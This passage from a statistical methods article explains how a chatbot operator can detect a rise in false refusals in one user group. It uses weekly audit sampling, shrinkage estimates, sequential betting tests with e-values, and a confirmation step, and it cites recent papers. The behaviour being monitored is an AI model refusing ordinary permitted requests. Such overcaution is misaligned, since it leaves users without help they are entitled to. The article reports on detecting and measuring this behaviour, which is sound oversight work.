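| Bets | Wait with one group | Wait with twenty groups | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet from the start | 45 weeks | 49 weeks | 5% chance of ever raising one |
| A new bet every week, with shrinking stakes | 17 weeks | 21 weeks | 5% chance of ever raising one |
| A new bet every week, each with 1/52 of the stake | 11 weeks | 15 weeks | 5% for each year's bets |
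| A new bet every week, each with a full stake | 4.6 weeks | 9.2 weeks | At least 20 weeks on average before the first |

With full stakes every week, the operator detects the fault as fast as if they had known when it would begin, but a false alarm is now certain eventually. Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that if the operator reports the first alarm and nothing has changed, everything in that report is false, however long the average wait for a false alarm.

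The higher threshold for twenty groups matters even more with restarts. The survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that limiting each stream's false alarms limits only their average number across all streams. Twenty groups with a threshold of 20 each could produce one false alarm a week. In a simulation by Dandapanthula and Ramdas with 100 streams and no changes, restarted charts that ignored the number of streams raised a false alarm in 97% of runs, compared with 3% for their own procedure. When ten streams did change, their procedure took about 85 observations to identify eight of them, while the unadjusted charts took 61.

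The procedure uses the e-Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which lowers the threshold when several streams show signs of degradation at once. Only one group is faulty here, so the threshold stays at 400.

### Checking more conversations from small groups

If people check 100 conversations from every group each week, they check 100 from the affected group instead of 40. The waits fall from 4.6 to 1.8 weeks for one group and from 9.2 to 3.7 weeks for twenty. The overall rate becomes less precise, because the group with 62% of the traffic now gets 5% of the checks.

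*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) offers one useful compromise for operators who keep a running interval for every group and add these up to get one for the overall rate. If all checks cost the same and outcomes vary equally within each group, the overall interval is narrowest when each group's share of the checks is proportional to its traffic share raised to the power 2/3. In the example, this gives the large group about 684 checks and each small one about 69.

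| Allocation of 2,000 checks | Checks per small group | Wait, one group | Wait, twenty groups | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By traffic | 40 | 4.6 weeks | 9.2 weeks | 0.44 points |
| Hait's rule | 69 | 2.7 weeks | 5.3 weeks | 0.51 points |
| Earlier compromise | 80 | 2.3 weeks | 4.6 weeks | 0.59 points |
| Equal | 100 | 1.8 weeks | 3.7 weeks | 1.23 points |

Hait's rule and the earlier compromise both provide most of equal allocation's gain in speed, but lose much less sensitivity to changes that affect everyone. If an update raised the false refusal rate from 4% to 5% for all users, the overall rate for a week would rise by more than two standard errors with checks allocated in proportion to traffic, but by less than one under equal allocation.

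An operator who wants a running interval for the overall rate should still calculate it directly from all the weighted results. Hait shows that adding up separate intervals for J equally large groups makes the overall interval at least √J times as wide, or about 4.5 times for twenty groups.

Extra checks also help shrinkage. Five weeks at 100 a week would give 500 conversations and about 40 false refusals, and the estimate would then be 6.3% even under the 1-point assumption. But extra checks don't shorten the 40-week delay added when a bet has run through 50 good weeks, because the gambler loses money faster in the good weeks and wins it back faster afterwards.

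### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose the rate rises to 6% instead of 8%. After 200 conversations and 12 refusals, the shrunk estimates are 4.7% and 5.7%, and on average neither ever exceeds 6%. A gambler who still bets on 8% needs about 47 weeks to reach 20, because her bets are much too large for such a small change. If she bet on 6%, she would need 16.5 weeks.

She can't know the size of the rise in advance, but she can split her stake equally between the two bets. Her wealth will then be at least half what it would have been if she had staked everything on the better bet. It reaches 20 after about six weeks if the rate is 8% and about 20 weeks if it is 6%.

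**The grader may err more often in this group.** *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that automated and human labels differed by more than 5% in six of ten languages. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), graders usually agreed with people more than 85% of the time on whether a model had complied or refused, but agreement was notably lower for Igbo.

Suppose the affected group writes in Swahili, and the operator replaces its reviewers with the poor Swahili grader from the earlier example. That grader reports 7.2% when the true rate is 4%, and its mistakes raise the gambler's wealth to 20 after about 290 conversations even if nothing has changed. The grader reads 20,000 conversations a week, so the false alarm would come within hours. Shrinkage would hardly reduce the error, because 20,000 conversations get a weight of 98% even under the 1-point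 assumption.

*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) reports this kind of failure in monitoring a model that identifies types of forest. A test that treated predicted errors as real ones raised an alarm before the error rate had passed its limit.

Betting against the grader's own old rate of 7.2% would prevent the first false alarm, but only while the grader's error rates stay the same. An update that changes the chatbot's style could make the grader wrongly flag 7.3% of ordinary conversations instead of 5%. It would then report a rate of 9.4%, the same as after a real doubling. So the operator still needs people to check conversations from this group after the update.

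**Repeat users.** Suppose the 200 conversations come from 20 users with ten each. If outcomes are as strongly correlated within users as in the earlier example of faulty servers, those conversations provide about as much information as 90 independent ones. The shrunk estimates fall to 4.8% and 6.7%.

The effect on the sequential test is worse, because its limit on false alarms no longer holds. One user who asks ten similar questions and gets ten false refusals multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1,024, which can set off even the alarm used for monitoring twenty groups. A random 40 of the group's 20,000 weekly conversations will rarely include the same person twice, unless a few heavy users dominate.

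If the group's normal rate was really 5%, the gambler's bet against 4% is no longer fair, and her chance of ever raising a false alarm could be as high as 29% instead of 5%. Estimating the old rate from 800 earlier conversations and betting against the upper end of its margin of error, about 5.1%, would prevent most such mistakes, but detecting the doubling would then take ten weeks instead of 4.6.

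Alarms tuned on past data have a similar weakness, because a threshold that worked well in one population could perform badly in the next. *KAISEN* reports a test of a restarted chart on the gap between two groups of simulated patients. At the middle of three alarm settings, the chart caught 40 of 48 planted changes and raised 27 false alarms. All 27 came from one of three sets of simulated patients, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another.

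### What each method contributes

| | Shrinkage | Sequential test | Audit sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How high is each group's rate? | Is there enough evidence of a rise to act now? | Which conversations should people check? |
| Needs | A realistic value for how far groups differ | A reliable old rate or comparison group, and a start date | Group labels before checking, and each group's share of traffic |
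| Guarantees | Smaller errors on average if the assumed variation is right, but no limit on false alarms | A limit on false alarms, however often the operator looks | Unbiased rates for every listed group and, with weights, overall |
| Can miss | One group that is unlike the rest | Brief faults, late faults and rises smaller than the bet assumes | Faults in groups that nobody listed |
| In the example | 5.4% or 7.3% after 200 conversations | Alarm after 4.6 weeks for one group or 9.2 for twenty | Cuts those waits to 1.8 and 3.7 weeks |

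### One combined procedure

The methods work well together because sampling supplies the data, shrinkage describes the groups and the sequential test decides when to investigate. With 2,000 checks a week, an operator could proceed as follows:

1. Each week, reviewers check 470 random conversations from the large group and 70 from each small one, with at most one per user. They keep 200 checks in reserve.
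2. The operator publishes each group's raw rate next to two shrunk estimates, one for each plausible value of the standard deviation between groups.
3. For every group, the operator starts new bets each week with a full stake, half on 6% and half on 8%. The alarm goes off when a group's combined wealth reaches 400.
4. After an alarm, reviewers use two weeks of reserve checks to read 400 new conversations from that group. The operator then tests once for a rise above 4% and once for a gap with the large group, each at the 5% level.
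5. If both tests are significant, the operator treats the change as real and looks for its cause. Otherwise all the bets start again.

The standard error of the overall rate is 0.60 points. A doubling sets off the alarm after about six weeks on average, so the whole process takes about eight weeks. The two final tests together would confirm a real doubling roughly 85% of the time. A rise to 6% would take about 21 weeks to set off the alarm.

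With the confirmation step, the operator can use the fast version of the alarm. Its false alarms come at least 20 weeks apart on average across all twenty groups. If nothing has changed, each false alarm has at most about a 5% chance of passing both tests, so false confirmations should be at least 400 weeks, or nearly eight years, apart on average. This works only if the 400 conversations are new.

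If privacy rules allow it, reviewers can read unchecked conversations from the period that set off the alarm instead of waiting for later ones. This also works for a fault that has since disappeared. Comparing the old and new models on the same questions can then show whether the model changed or the group's questions did.

The gambler has to bet on the actual grades. Shrunk estimates contain other groups' results, so betting on them would make the game unfair. But she can use last week's shrunk estimate to set the size of this week's bet, because it uses only past data. If that estimate were 7.3%, for example, a false refusal would multiply her wealth by 7.3/4 and any other outcome would multiply it by 92.7/96. If it were 4% or lower, she would bet nothing.

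An automated grader could reduce the number of human checks, provided the operator corrects it separately in each group. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) shows that Neyman allocation, which chooses the conversations to check so that the estimate is as precise as possible for a fixed number of checks, can be a poor choice for a betting test. It rarely selects cases in which the grader is confident, and each of those cases gets a large weight when reviewers do check it. If the grader is wrong in just one of them, the loss could bankrupt the gambler, so she has to keep all her bets small.

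In one example from the SOLD paper, the grader is 99% sure that only the new model answered a question correctly. Neyman allocation selects this question a sixth as often as one on which the grader is very unsure, yet it limits the bets eleven times as strongly. SOLD selects each question with a probability at least proportional to how far its result could fall below what the gambler expects.

The comparison used updates to language models such as Llama 3, a large set of exam questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 as the grader. Random sampling with a corrected grader needed 1.36 times as many human labels as SOLD. Random sampling without the grader needed 5.4 times as many, and Neyman allocation with the grader needed 9.5 times as many. An operator can therefore get most of the benefit by correcting a good grader and sampling at random within each group.

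### Which parts researchers have tested together

Zhou, Xie and Liu tested the largest part of the procedure using SOLD, which selects what people label, corrects the grader and stops when there is enough evidence to classify an update as better, worse or about the same. SOLD made no wrong decisions in 1,600 runs on the exam questions, nor did the other methods. But each run assessed an update on a whole set of questions, not for separate user groups, and SOLD does not use shrinkage.

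Several studies combined two of the methods. Chugg and colleagues tested betting with uneven sampling, and Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, chose test questions while keeping an anytime-valid interval for one model's accuracy. Csillag and colleagues combined corrected predictions with a betting test and with a detector that estimates when a change occurred. With true labels for about 0.5% of cases, their test found the simulated drift much sooner than a labels-only test, and their detector found a change that the labels alone did not reveal.

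*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) corrects automated predictions and then applies shrinkage, but does not include a sequential test. The method shrinks each estimate towards the predictions for that problem instead of towards a common average. This could help the affected group in the example, because a good grader would report a high rate there and the estimate would no longer be pulled towards 4%.

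Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, came closest to the problem of user groups. They tested whether language models gave different answers to election questions when told about the user's demographics or politics. They used the other comparisons to learn how the grader's scores relate to human judgements, then corrected the result with labels from the comparison of interest. This narrowed the confidence intervals when labels were scarce.

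They also prove that, in large samples, such sharing improves on the usual best-weighted correction only if the relation between scores and judgements is not a straight line. A straight line fits any two points, so a grader that gives only yes-or-no verdicts can't meet this condition; it would need more than two possible scores. They use data from a single date, 4 November 2024, and leave changes over time to future work.

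Some papers also combine shrinkage with sequential methods. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) pools information across test questions and ends an evaluation once the result is precise enough. This saves effort, which is a different aim from limiting false alarms in a monitor that never stops. In vaccine safety, *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) combines a sequential test with a distribution of systematic errors, estimated from dozens of outcomes that the vaccine should not affect. A chatbot's operator could similarly estimate how far measured rates drift on their own by using groups and questions that an update should not affect.

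None of these studies combined sampling, shrinkage and a sequential test on a chatbot's user groups, or tested the confirmation step proposed here. An operator can try the whole procedure on stored conversations before relying on it. To imitate the doubling, the operator would choose a week and relabel about 4% of one group's successful answers as false refusals from that week onward. Repeating this with different groups and weeks would show how long detection takes and how often the alarm identifies the wrong group.
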